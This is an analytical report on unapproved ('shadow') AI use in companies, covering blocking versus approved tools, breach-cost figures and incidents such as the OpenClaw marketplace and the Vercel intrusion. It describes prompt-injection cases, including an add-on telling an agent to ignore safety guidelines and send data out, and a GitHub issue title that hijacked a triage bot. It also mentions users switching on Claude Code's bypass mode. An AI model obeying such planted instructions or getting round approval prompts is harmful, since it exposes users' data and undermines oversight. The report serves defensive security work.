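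Some causes of unapproved AI use would exist even at a company with no restrictions. Anyone can open a free chatbot on a phone. Executives spoke enthusiastically about AI before there were rules, and staff took that as permission to experiment. Training covered sensitive data but rarely unapproved tools. Suppliers also switched on new AI features in already approved software, and employees tried them out.

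Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues count the use of such unassessed features as shadow AI. An employee who clicks a new button in an approved program has not bypassed any control, so this definition covers some behaviour that no restriction could have caused. The interviewees did not measure how much each cause contributed, so the study supports the claim that slow or missing approved tools are one cause among several. It gives less support to blocking as a cause, because most operators had blocked little.

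### How the operators responded

Most operators combined several types of control, and more of them relied on watching what staff did than on preventing it.

| Control | What the operators did |
|---|---|
| Blocking | A few blocked all unapproved tools, either early or after they had provided an alternative. Others blocked particular tools. All of them blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, following government advice. |
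| Monitoring | Software logged visits to AI services and flagged uploads of sensitive data. At one operator it raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. |
| Steering | Warning screens told staff not to share sensitive data. Some operators switched off risky features, such as agents, and left the rest of a tool available. |
| Exceptions | Staff could make a formal request in which somebody accepted the risk, or a department could experiment within agreed limits. |
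| Substitution | The operator provided an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, and sometimes connected it to internal data or added a closed area for experiments. |
| Training | Staff took courses, often mandatory, on generative AI and the handling of data. |

Operators that preferred monitoring to blocking said it let them see what staff wanted and talk to them about it. They used what they learned to decide which tools to buy, and blocking would have made that harder.

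### What a block can change

A rule against a tool creates unapproved use by definition, which makes the effect of blocking easy to misread. Suppose 500 of the retailer's employees use public chatbots for work, and the company has no rule against it. It then bans the chatbots and blocks them on its network, and 200 employees carry on using their phones. (These figures are invented.)

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
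|---|---|---|
| People breaking a rule | 0 | 200 |
| People whose use the company can see | 500 | 0 |
| People sending company text to outside services | 500 | 200 |

This ban would look like a failure in a survey about rule-breaking and a complete success in the company's network logs. The last row matters most for leaks, and the ban cut that number by more than half. But the remaining 200 people use accounts the company cannot monitor, so it would not find out if one of them pasted in the customer database.

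Many of the CSIRO interviewees expected staff to move to personal devices in this way. One said that once staff used their own devices, the operator could not see what they were doing or talk to them about it. Another pointed out that anyone can photograph a screen. Some feared that heavy-handed blocks would damage trust and discourage useful experiments.

These beliefs are plausible, but the interviews do not test them. Leaders who chose not to block AI tools have a motive to believe that blocking fails, and those who did block them cannot see what employees do on their phones. The evidence in the wider literature is not much stronger. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that other writers also criticize bans for pushing staff to hide their AI use, but that much of the advice on shadow AI is based on little data. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves about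 as much risk as baseline measures do. The result of such a model depends on how many people it assumes will obey the ban, which is the fact in dispute.

### The operator that blocked early

One of the 27 operators reported no shadow AI. Its interviewee credited an early and complete block on unapproved tools, introduced while ChatGPT was first becoming popular.

The block may really have worked, since an early block could have stopped staff from forming the habit of using chatbots. At another operator, staff were already using ChatGPT when the company wrote its policies, and the interviewee blamed inertia for the use that continued. Lack of demand is not an obvious explanation, because the interviewee at the operator with the block also described databases from the 1980s, and poor internal systems were one reason staff elsewhere turned to chatbots.

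The operator may also be unable to see what its staff do. A complete block removes the network traffic that would reveal unapproved use, and a senior manager is unlikely to hear about a chatbot on somebody's phone. A review of 107 studies of unapproved technology, which Canale and Soulis cite, concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much of it their companies use. The interviews cannot show which explanation is right, but the case still counts against the view that blocking never works. An anonymous survey of that operator's staff would be a cheap way to learn more.

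### Developers who hid their AI use

Interviews with people who moved their AI use to personal devices give better evidence that bans push staff to do this. For *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2026), Cha, Jackson and colleagues interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals between May 2024 and February 2025. Eight described employers that banned generative AI altogether, and five of the eight said they had used it secretly. Three participants said they used it on a personal laptop rather than on company devices.

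These developers had unusually strong reasons to break the rule. Many rely on a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, so they cannot glance over a page to find a mistake. One said that checking 1,000 lines of code character by character would take a whole day, whereas ChatGPT could tell him which line had the missing parentheses. Others used AI to describe diagrams and screenshots from colleagues so that they did not have to keep asking a sighted colleague for help. One participant described having to choose between using AI secretly and risking slower work. In the cost model, complying with the ban was a far greater burden for them than for most employees, and the possible penalty did not deter five of the eight.

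That makes the eight interviewees a poor guide to how many other developers would break a ban. Eight people are also too few for a reliable percentage, and some of the other three may not have wanted to admit breaking one. The interviews also don't show that a ban increases AI use. These developers wanted the tools anyway, and the ban affected where they used them and whom they told.

Fear of restrictions also led people to hide uses that their employer allowed. One participant described a permitted use to the company vaguely, worried that the details would lead to new limits. Another, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had ignored several cases of AI use because the people seemed responsible and their work had improved. A company that relies on managers to report violations would not have heard about these cases.

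### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned at the end of the month. The ban is the closest thing to a natural experiment on this question because it applied to the whole country at once, regardless of what companies or employees wanted. Researchers could therefore compare Italians with people in similar countries that had no ban.

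In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) examined whether people tried to evade Italy's ban on ChatGPT. They compared Italy with other EU countries on Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a connection appear to come from another country, and on the use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

Searches for VPNs in Italy jumped by 52 points on Google's normalized scale on the first working day of the ban, then faded over the next three days. (The scale measures relative interest, not the percentage of searches that were about VPNs.) Over the week, about 9 percent more Italians than expected connected to Tor through bridges, which are entry points that are hard for firewalls to recognize. The number who used ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

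Kreitmeir and Raschky think the searches faded because people had found a way back to ChatGPT, but some may have given up or switched to a tool that was still available, such as GitHub Copilot. Neither measure shows that anybody reached ChatGPT or wanted it for work. Many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices, so Kreitmeir and Raschky expect that people got round the ban mainly on private devices and home networks. If so, the Italian ban moved some use out of employers' sight, the effect that the Australian managers feared.

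### What developers' output adds

The same study examined the public work of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It compared four working days just before the ban with four just after, and subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. Italian developers' overall output did not change significantly, except that they closed fewer issues (bug reports and change requests). Less experienced users became slightly more productive, perhaps because they no longer lost time on ChatGPT's wrong answers.

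People still sometimes repeat a much larger figure, that Italy's ChatGPT ban halved developers' output. It comes from an earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced. The 50 percent fall applied only to software releases in the first two working days, among users who listed an employer or other organization. On an average day, about 2.4 percent of those users published a release, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. The other measures of output showed no significant fall.

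*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, reached a different conclusion. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. It found that losing ChatGPT lowered Italian developers' productivity by 6.4 percent, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes to other people's code. Unlike Kreitmeir and Raschky, it found the largest productivity gains among less experienced developers.

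The two studies used different comparison countries and measures, so the length of the period studied may not be the only reason they disagree. If Bonabi and colleagues are right, many developers either did not get round the ban or lost time doing so, because output over four weeks would have changed little if everyone could easily get back to ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues concluded that VPNs and other AI tools made little difference to their results. If Kreitmeir and Raschky are right, the lack of an overall effect could mean that developers quickly got round the ban, or that ChatGPT was not yet helping them much in April 2023.

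The Italian case therefore shows that a ban sends some people looking for ways round it, but not how many succeeded or whether more people used ChatGPT during the ban than before. It is also an imperfect model of a company rule. Employees may be less willing to break an employer's rule than Italians were to get round a government's website block with a VPN at home, because they could lose their jobs. But a company's block is easier to get round, because it covers only the company's own network and devices.

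### When an approved tool arrives

Approved tools did not end the use of unapproved AI at the operators CSIRO studied. In several cases, staff had used public tools before the operator had a policy and kept using them after it introduced an approved tool, most often Copilot. The interviewees thought the approved tools reduced the risk, and some expected it to fall further. One planned to cancel people's own subscriptions once Copilot arrived, and another expected to block public tools after providing an official version.

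Some people said they had not switched because the approved tool lacked features or was hard to get. Others preferred ChatGPT or Claude, and one operator told them that Copilot could run some of the same models. Approved tools also cost money, and a company that buys licences for only some of its staff leaves the rest without a substitute.

An approved substitute can also be unusable for some of the people who need it most. One blind developer's company built an internal version of ChatGPT for employees, but it did not work with his screen reader, so he effectively had no approved chatbot. A count of licences issued would not have shown this.

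In the global survey of 48,000 people, 70 percent of AI users at work had used free public tools and 42 percent had used their employer's. These figures add up to 112 percent, so at least 12 percent had used both, and as many as 42 percent could have. Some of those people may have had permission to use the public tools, but having an approved tool clearly does not stop people from using others.

Approved tools may still reduce shadow AI despite these findings. CSIRO's interviewees did not count users of unapproved tools before and after a rollout, so use could have fallen by 80 percent and still been described as persistent. Comparing operators with and without an approved tool would not help much. An operator may buy Copilot because so many of its staff already use ChatGPT, so operators with approved tools could have more shadow AI than the others even if the tools reduced it.

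### Whether the same holds for agents

Nearly all of this evidence concerns chatbots. CSIRO's interviewees reported no unapproved agents, and several were emphatic that staff were only chatting with public tools, not building or running software that acted by itself.

Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8 percent of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43 percent used two or more AI coding environments. Some of the MCP servers were missing from the company's central inventory. The same vendor says that security teams see only about a third of their organization's AI use, but it offers to find the rest, so it has an interest in reporting a low figure.

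Both findings may be accurate, because software companies and water utilities employ very different people. A missing inventory entry does not mean that anyone broke a rule, and an installed MCP server does not mean that an agent did anything harmful. Some of the operators had also switched off agent features in the tools they allowed.

The managers' denials are weak evidence, because unapproved agents are much harder to see than chatbot use. The monitoring they described mostly looked for visits to public AI services and uploads of sensitive data, while a home-made agent may look like an ordinary script. They also described practices that come close to shadow agents. Administrators could install whatever they wanted, and developers installed tools or ran models before asking for approval. Some staff built systems that let a model search company documents, and the operator found out only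 when those staff wanted to share them. Any of these setups could become a shadow agent if somebody gave the model permission to change files or send messages.

Restrictions may not affect agents the way they affect chatbots. An employee can use a chatbot on a personal phone by retyping a paragraph, but an agent is useful only if it can reach the company's mailboxes, code or records. A company that controls those connections can make unapproved agents much less useful, even if it cannot monitor every laptop. But employees with an approved agent can get around its limits without installing anything, as Claude Code users do when they turn on bypass mode.

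### A rollout that could settle it

A company that plans to provide an approved assistant and block public chatbots could test both by introducing them at different times in different departments. Suppose it has 2,400 office staff in 30 departments and assigns the departments to three groups by lot:

| | Months 1 to 3 | Months 4 to 6 | From month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No change | Assistant | Assistant and block |
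| Group B | No change | Block | Assistant and block |
| Group C | No change | No change | Assistant and block |

In months 4 to 6, comparing B with C shows the effect of the block without a substitute, and comparing A with C shows the effect of the assistant without a block. From month 7 the groups have the same arrangement, so any difference between A and B would show whether it matters if the block or the assistant came first. Some of the Australian operators insisted on providing a tool before blocking anything, and this comparison would test whether they were right. Random assignment prevents the company from giving the assistant first to the departments that already use AI the most. Assigning whole departments rather than individuals makes it less likely that a blocked employee will borrow a colleague's access.

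Use on personal devices is hard to measure because network logs cannot show it and employees may not admit to it in a survey. One solution is to give a random half of each group a list of four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", and ask only how many are true. The other half gets the same list plus "I used an AI tool for work that the company has not approved". Nobody reveals which statements apply to them. If the first half averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30 percent of people have used an unapproved tool.

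This method protects employees but gives imprecise results. With 800 people in each group and typical variation in the answers, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 percentage points, and more if people in the same department behave alike. The company would need to repeat the survey or work with other employers to detect a modest effect. It could also track how many files staff send to personal email accounts, since people who want to use a chatbot at home need to get the material there, though this would miss photographs of screens.

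If restrictions lead more staff to use unapproved tools, group B should have more people using them in months 4 to 6 than group C. If the block only moves existing users to personal devices, B should have fewer users overall but more on personal devices. If approved substitutes end unapproved use, it should fall close to zero in group A and stay there long after the assistant is no longer new. Three months may be too short to see that, so the company should keep surveying after everyone has the same tools.

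One operator credited its lack of shadow AI to an early block. The trial could not test this because most office workers already know how to use a chatbot, but it may still be possible to test with agents. Where staff have not yet started using their own agents, a company could block unapproved ones in some departments from the start, offer an approved one in others, and count the unapproved agents in both groups a year later.

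## What harm has come from unapproved AI tools and agents?

There is much less evidence that unapproved AI use causes harm than that it is common. *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the security vendor Reco found 80 percent of the AI tools it observed ran without IT oversight. But the Australian infrastructure managers CSIRO interviewed described mostly minor incidents.

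The possible harm depends on what the tool can reach. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot exposes that contract, while one who connects an agent to a work mailbox exposes everything in the mailbox, including messages that arrive later, to anyone who takes over the agent or steals its token.

### Data pasted into chatbots

In the best-known early case, Samsung discovered in 2023 that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, and it banned generative AI tools for its staff. Canale and Soulis, who recount the case, do not mention any misuse of the code by outsiders. The ban came after the uploads, so the employees may not have broken any rule about which tools they could use.

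The most quoted figures on the cost of shadow AI come from an annual study of data breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the study, and IBM, which sells security products and consulting, sponsors and publishes it. The 2026 edition covers 602 organizations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, and IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled in a year to 43 percent. In the 2025 edition, one organization in five reported a breach due to shadow AI.

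Kiteworks, a security vendor, reports in *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026), its reading of the new edition, that 49 percent of the shadow AI incidents led to data loss or compromise, 42 percent disrupted operations and 21 percent led to a regulatory fine. If only about half led to data loss or compromise, the 43 percent probably includes incidents that were not data breaches.

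IBM counts attacks on a company's own AI models and applications separately from shadow AI. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one organization in five reported such an attack, and 92 percent of those organizations lacked proper access controls for their AI.

### What the cost figures can show

For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, Ponemon interviewed 3,470 security staff and executives who had dealt with breaches at 600 organizations. The average cost of a breach consisted of $1.47 million for detection and investigation, $1.38 million for lost business, $1.20 million for the response afterwards and $0.39 million for notifying people. Lost business includes damage to reputation, which a company can only estimate. The breaches involved between 2,960 and 113,620 records each, so the averages don't cover leaks as small as one pasted contract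 or thefts of millions of records.

The most repeated figure from the 2025 edition is that high levels of shadow AI "added" $670,000 to the cost of a breach. Adebayo repeated it in September 2026, more than five weeks after IBM published newer results. The figure is the difference in breach costs between companies with high levels of shadow AI and those with low levels or none, so it does not show that shadow AI caused the extra cost.

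Differences in location alone could produce a gap of that size. The average US breach cost $10.22 million in 2025, while the simple average for the other 15 countries and regions in the study was about $3.8 million. If the share of US companies were ten percentage points higher in the group with high levels of shadow AI, that would account for nearly all of the $670,000. Company size could have a similar effect, because large companies have more staff who might use chatbots and more customers to notify after a breach.

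The investigation itself could also create a link between unapproved AI and higher breach costs, because a longer search costs more and is more likely to find unapproved tools. Among companies with AI policies, only 34 percent regularly audited for unapproved AI, so some companies that reported little or none may not have looked. Unless Ponemon adjusted for such differences, a company cannot assume it would save $670,000 by eliminating unapproved AI.

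Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the cost of shadow AI incidents as "$5.39 million versus $4.63 million". Kiteworks makes clear that the second number is the previous year's figure for shadow AI incidents, not the cost of breaches without shadow AI. The cost of breaches of all kinds rose 12 percent over the same period, which accounts for most of the increase for shadow AI incidents.

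It is possible to estimate the cost of the remaining breaches from the published averages, assuming that the shares and the averages describe the same breaches:

| Edition | Share involving shadow AI | Their average cost | Average for all breaches | Implied average for the rest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 percent | $4.63 million | $4.44 million | $4.39 million | $0.24 million |
| 2026 | 43 percent | $5.39 million | $4.99 million | $4.69 million | $0.70 million |

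On this reading, the gap nearly tripled in a year. But the assumption may be wrong if some companies reported a shadow AI incident unrelated to the breach whose cost Ponemon estimated. Even if the gap is real, the objections to the $670,000 figure would also apply to it.

Ponemon studied only companies that had suffered a breach, so its figures also cannot show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. A study like IBM's could help the retailer estimate the cost of a leak from its marketing employee's unreviewed tool, but not the likelihood of one.

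### OpenClaw on employees' laptops

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, became popular in early 2026. Chang, Narajala and Habler, of the security vendor Cisco, write that on a laptop it could run commands, read and write files, control a browser, manage email and calendars, and carry out scheduled jobs. It took requests through apps such as WhatsApp and kept a memory between sessions. Its documentation acknowledged that no setup was "perfectly secure". An employee who installed it on a work laptop could give it access to company files and accounts without asking anybody.

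Anyone can publish add-ons for OpenClaw on a marketplace called ClawHub. Chang and colleagues scanned the top-ranked add-on, "What Would Elon Do?", and got nine security findings, two critical and five high-severity. It instructed the agent to send data to the add-on author's server without the user's knowledge. It also contained a prompt injection that told the agent to ignore its safety guidelines. Chang and colleagues called it "functionally malware".

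Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly wrote the add-on and published it as an experiment. According to 404 Media, it displayed a message telling users that they had been hacked, "harmlessly". O'Reilly told The Stack that he had raised its download count above 4,000 himself, and that he could do so because ClawHub did not check for repeat downloads by the same person. He wrote in the add-on's description, reproduced in Open Skill Index's *What Would Elon Do?*, that the original sent only an anonymous ping, a brief signal that the code had run.

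Cisco's post does not mention the experiment. An opinion piece in TechRadar repeats the finding and adds that users had downloaded the add-on thousands of times, although O'Reilly's script accounted for most of that count. The episode shows that a hostile add-on could have reached the top of the list, but not that anyone lost data.

Criminals put malicious add-ons on the ClawHub marketplace. The security firm Koi (2026) found 341 among the first 2,857 add-ons it examined. Of these, 335 included instructions to install supposedly required software that actually stole data from Macs, The Hacker News (2026) reported. By February 16, Koi had counted 824 malicious add-ons, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 add-ons, so the malicious share had fallen from 12 percent to under 8 percent. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, cites a higher early estimate by Bitdefender, which found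 malicious code in about 17 percent of the add-ons it analysed.

ClawHub then began screening add-ons automatically. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious add-ons that the screening had not blocked, including one whose author had made the file too large for the scanners. OpenClaw deleted all five. The firms that counted malicious add-ons sell security products, and they counted uploads, not installations. Download counts are also a poor guide to the number of victims, as O'Reilly's experiment showed.

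Some organizations responded with restrictions. Cisco (2026) recommends testing OpenClaw in a sandbox, under an account without administrator rights, and says it does this itself. Cisco also sells software that can block the OpenClaw site on company devices. The TechRadar article reports that China banned OpenClaw from government systems, but it is a weak source for the ban because it also left the most important detail out of the add-on story.

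Some developers appear to have had OpenClaw installed on their machines without their consent. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), published on the technology news site LWN, relays an account of an attack on Cline, a coding tool. The attacker put an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue, and an AI bot that sorted the issues carried it out. This gave the attacker the credential needed to publish a new version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw. About 4,000 people or automated systems downloaded it in eight hours. A company that finds OpenClaw on a laptop therefore cannot assume that the employee installed it.

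No company appears to have publicly confirmed losing data or money because an employee chose to run OpenClaw. Chang and colleagues mention reports that it leaked keys and credentials, but they name no corporate victim. Victims may have stayed quiet or never traced a stolen password to an add-on. The published evidence shows a serious danger and real attempts to exploit it, but not how much companies lost.

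### The intrusion at Vercel

A confirmed case at Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, began with a tool from another company, Context.ai. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes the tool as a consumer product, launched in June 2025, whose AI agents helped users make documents, presentations and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

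In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems and shut the product down. In April, it concluded that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens and used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's work Google account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker decrypted some customers' environment variables, settings that an application reads when it runs and that can include passwords and access keys. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back, and the attacker obtained variables without that mark.

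Vercel first identified a limited subset of affected customers and later found a few more. It told customers to replace the exposed credentials. Working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, it found no tampering with the software packages it publishes, and it declared the incident closed in October. The Hacker News (2026) reported that somebody claiming responsibility was selling the stolen data for $2 million, but Trend Micro, a security vendor, called the alleged sale unverified. The asking price would be a poor measure of the damage, and Vercel's bulletin gives no figure for the cost.

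Neither company says whether the employee was allowed to use the tool. Context.ai writes that Vercel was not its customer, so Vercel probably never formally reviewed the tool. It adds that Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Vercel's bulletin mentions neither the "Allow All" grant nor those settings. Each company has a reason to emphasize the other's part in the failure.

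In *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*, the research firm Forrester attributes the intrusion to a gap in how companies define a vendor. If a company reviews security only when it buys a product, nobody reviews a tool that an employee signs up for alone.

Neither company says the AI itself did anything wrong. The attacker stole a token, as in the Drift theft, where approval had not protected the chatbot's customers. A review at Vercel could still have limited the harm if the company had then refused the "Allow All" request. A Google Workspace setting that prevents employees from granting such access to outside apps could have blocked the request without anyone reviewing this tool.

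Knowing about the tool might also have helped Vercel react sooner. Context.ai told one affected customer about the intrusion in March, before it knew about the stolen tokens. A security team that knew about the connection could have asked Context.ai about the intrusion or revoked the token as a precaution, but Vercel's team may not have known about it.

Vercel concluded from its investigation that the attack on Context.ai's Google connection might have affected hundreds of users across many organizations. Other companies may therefore have had intrusions that they have not disclosed or traced to the tool.

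### Incidents that nobody can classify

Companies rarely disclose whether an AI tool involved in a breach was approved. Even Vercel, which named the tool and described the attacker's route, didn't say. Estimates of the harm from unapproved AI tools therefore involve guesswork and may be too high or too low.

The figure may be too low because many incidents leave little evidence, as when staff use chatbots on their own phones. If a thief uses a password that an unapproved agent exposed, investigators may find only a valid login. An employee who hid the tool from the company also has little reason to mention it after a breach.

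Ponemon's 43 percent may be too high if people labeled every AI incident as shadow AI. The Replit and PocketOS deletions involved agents that the founders had chosen, and the Cline attack put OpenClaw on machines whose owners had not asked for it. CSIRO's researchers counted new AI features in approved software as shadow AI, but Ponemon's interviewees may have differed on this, which could also affect the figure.

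Even an accurate label would not show how much harm came from bypassing the company's controls, because an approved tool might have failed in the same way. At Vercel, a stolen token from an approved product would have opened the same account if it had carried the same permissions. The harm caused by the bypass therefore depends on whether a review would have reduced those permissions, which is not clear from either company's description of the incident.

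## When should a company block an AI tool, and when should it offer a safe version?

When an employee wants a tool like the one from Context.ai, the company can block it or offer an alternative that does the same job with less access. The better choice depends largely on what the tool needs from the company, because an agent that needs a company login is far easier to block than a chatbot on an employee's phone.

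### The case for blocking

A company can lift a block, but it cannot reverse some of the harms that a block prevents. If the retailer bans a tool for six months and the tool turns out to be safe, the retailer has lost six months of use. If it allows the tool and a thief copies the customer database, it cannot undo the theft. Waiting therefore has some value while a company knows little about a tool, even if the tool is probably harmless.

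Prompt injection strengthens this argument because developers have no complete fix for it. A company that lets an agent read outside text and act on sensitive systems accepts some chance that an attack will succeed, and it cannot estimate that chance well.

A ban also makes it clear who is responsible. If nobody may connect an agent to the payroll system, whoever connects one has broken the rule. When agents are allowed with safeguards, the company may have to work out whether the reviewer, the administrator or the user made a mistake. But this clarity only helps once somebody notices the breach.

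In December 2025, the research firm Gartner argued for a block in a report titled *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. These browsers have an AI sidebar that can summarize the open page, and they can automate transactions on websites, according to Thurrott's *Gartner*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons. Planted text can hijack the browser, a phishing site can trick it into giving up credentials, and the AI service behind it receives any sensitive data on the page. Gartner also expects the browsers to make mistakes, such as booking the wrong flights, and expects employees to use them to complete the company's security training.

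AI browsers are good candidates for blocking. Staff can do the same work in an ordinary browser, though more slowly, and a company can usually control which programs run on its own laptops. The risk is also unusually hard to limit in other ways, because an AI browser may act with all of the employee's rights on websites where the employee is already signed in.

Gartner wants companies to block AI browsers until they can manage the risks, and says that cautious companies may need to do so for longer. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, replied that blanket bans rarely last and that companies should assess the AI service behind each browser. In newer tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, planted attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others. This gives Malik's approach some support and makes a single rule for all AI browsers look crude.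 A company that blocks AI browsers should write down what evidence would end the block, because otherwise it may stay in place long after the reasons for it have gone.

Governments have banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for a different reason. Australia barred it from government systems in February 2025 because it was concerned about foreign access to users' data, a risk that users cannot remove by changing a setting. All of CSIRO's operators also banned DeepSeek. Staff can use another chatbot for the same work, so these bans inconvenience them little and are poor evidence of how they would respond to a ban on every chatbot.

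### The case for an approved alternative

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out the opposite approach on September 7, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, it advised organizations to reduce shadow AI but not expect to eliminate it. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said organizations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". He recommended talking openly with staff about the tools they want and setting clear limits on their use.

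The NCSC expects staff to keep adopting new services before their employers have assessed them, and to do so more as AI gets cheaper. It asks people to think about which service they are using before they share data, and asks employers to find out why staff use unapproved tools. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* describes this as a call for a crackdown, but the passages it quotes are milder, and the NCSC does not ask people to stop using AI.

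The NCSC sells no AI products, but the main figure it cites comes from Microsoft, which does. Microsoft found that 71 percent of UK employees had used unapproved AI tools at work. The Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny reports a similar claim from the consultancy Deloitte that up to 53 percent of employees in large companies use AI tools for work, and nearly half of those do so through unofficial channels because their employer has not yet approved any. Both figures suggest that demand for AI tools is high, but they don't show how many people would switch to an approved one.

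An approved tool changes what happens to the data, even if staff keep some of their old habits. A consumer service may store what an employee types or use it to improve the service. A company that buys its own accounts can negotiate terms that forbid this, keep logs, and close an account when somebody leaves. A network block provides none of these protections when an employee switches to a phone.

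The approved tool has to be convenient, however. *The Shadow AI Catch-22*, by the assurance company DNV, which also sells cybersecurity services, recommends making it easier to reach than the unapproved one. An employee can open a free chatbot in seconds, so a company chatbot that requires a support ticket and a training course is at a disadvantage. DNV acknowledges that company versions may also lag behind consumer ones. It predicts that companies offering simple, approved tools will have fewer incidents than those with the strictest bans, but supports this with argument rather than data.

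Offering an approved tool can also increase the company's exposure. People who would never have used a chatbot may start pasting documents into it, and a flaw in one approved product can affect every employee who has it. EchoLeak, for example, was a flaw in a product that companies had bought. Replacing unapproved tools with an approved one is safest when the approved tool has less access than staff would have given the others, and riskier when the company gives it broad access to make it attractive.

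### What official guidance asks of companies using agents

The official advice on agents, which the NCSC helped to write, is stricter than the NCSC's own advice on chatbots. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote this non-binding guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centers of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on May 1, 2026.

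The six agencies say companies should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Companies should start with narrow permissions, widen them as testing shows that the agent works as intended, and withdraw them after failures. A person should approve high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. The agencies also suggest asking first whether the task needs an agent, since a company could, for example, stop producing a report that nobody reads.

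In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a company that wants to avoid delays gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, so nobody investigates for some time. The company's motive is realistic, and the scenario illustrates the opposite risk to the one in the NCSC's warning about shadow AI. Staff may avoid a control that slows them down, but a company that removes too much of the control may make the approved agent the bigger danger.

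Taken literally, the guidance would rule out the retailer's support agent, because customers' records are sensitive. But the agencies seem to expect companies to run such agents. Another of their scenarios describes an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up account details, and many of their recommendations, such as having a person approve high-stakes actions, would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. The low-risk limit makes most sense as a starting point, with the remaining controls as conditions for giving agents riskier work.

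The guidance is also hard to apply in full. It recommends roughly a hundred practices, from naming who is responsible for errors to requiring fresh cryptographic proof of an agent's identity before every privileged action. The agencies do not rank these by cost or benefit, so a small company would have to choose which to adopt. Human approval also needs careful design, because Anthropic's testers stopped so few dangerous commands.

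### A middle course

A company can combine the two approaches by making the delay proportional to the possible harm.

A company needs a register of its agents, with a named owner for each. The entry for the retailer's support agent would list the customer service manager as owner, the systems it can reach, the account it uses, what it can change and how to switch it off. ENERGO-PRO (2025), an energy company, has a similar arrangement in its AI policy. A committee of senior managers, lawyers, human resources staff and others approves the policy and keeps a register. AI systems have owners, and staff can take questions to a contact called the AI Navigator. The six agencies go further and want companies to compare the register regularly with the agents that are actually running, and to deny access to any unregistered agent.

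The register is most useful in an emergency. When a supplier reports a break-in, the company can see which tokens to revoke and whom to call. The company should not penalize employees for registering agents they have already built, because otherwise they will leave those agents off the register.

The next step is to match the review of each new tool to its risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that the retailer gets 40 requests a month, a full review takes 10 hours, and one employee has 140 hours a month for reviews. Reviewing every request fully would take 400 hours, so the backlog would grow every month and no deadline would be realistic. If 30 of the requests need only a 15-minute check, eight need three hours and two need 20 hours, the total falls to 71.5 hours. That is about half of the employee's review time, even though the riskiest tools get reviews twice as long.

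The agencies suggest classifying agents' actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. On a request form, staff could state whether the tool will handle data about customers or staff, whether it can change or send anything, and whether the company could undo the result. Some answers will be wrong, as Crane's answer about his token would have been, so the reviewer should check a sample of the requests that staff describe as low-risk.

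A review deadline has an effect only if something happens when the reviewer misses it. Automatically approving every overdue request would let dangerous tools through when reviewers are overworked. The company could instead approve overdue low-risk tools for use with public data and send overdue high-risk requests to a named manager, who has to decide or explain the delay to the employee.

The retailer could publish a list of uses that any employee may start without a request, such as drafting product descriptions in the approved chatbot or running a coding agent on test data in a sandbox. DNV advises companies to say which classes of data may go into which tool. Staff often misjudge which data is sensitive, so "No customer names, addresses or order numbers" is easier to follow than "no confidential information".

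For the tools it approves, the company can set defaults that users cannot loosen. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a settings file for Claude Code that an administrator installs on each machine. The example file blocks certain file reads, turns off bypass mode and makes Claude Code ignore developers' own permission rules. This removes most of the ways users turned off approval prompts.

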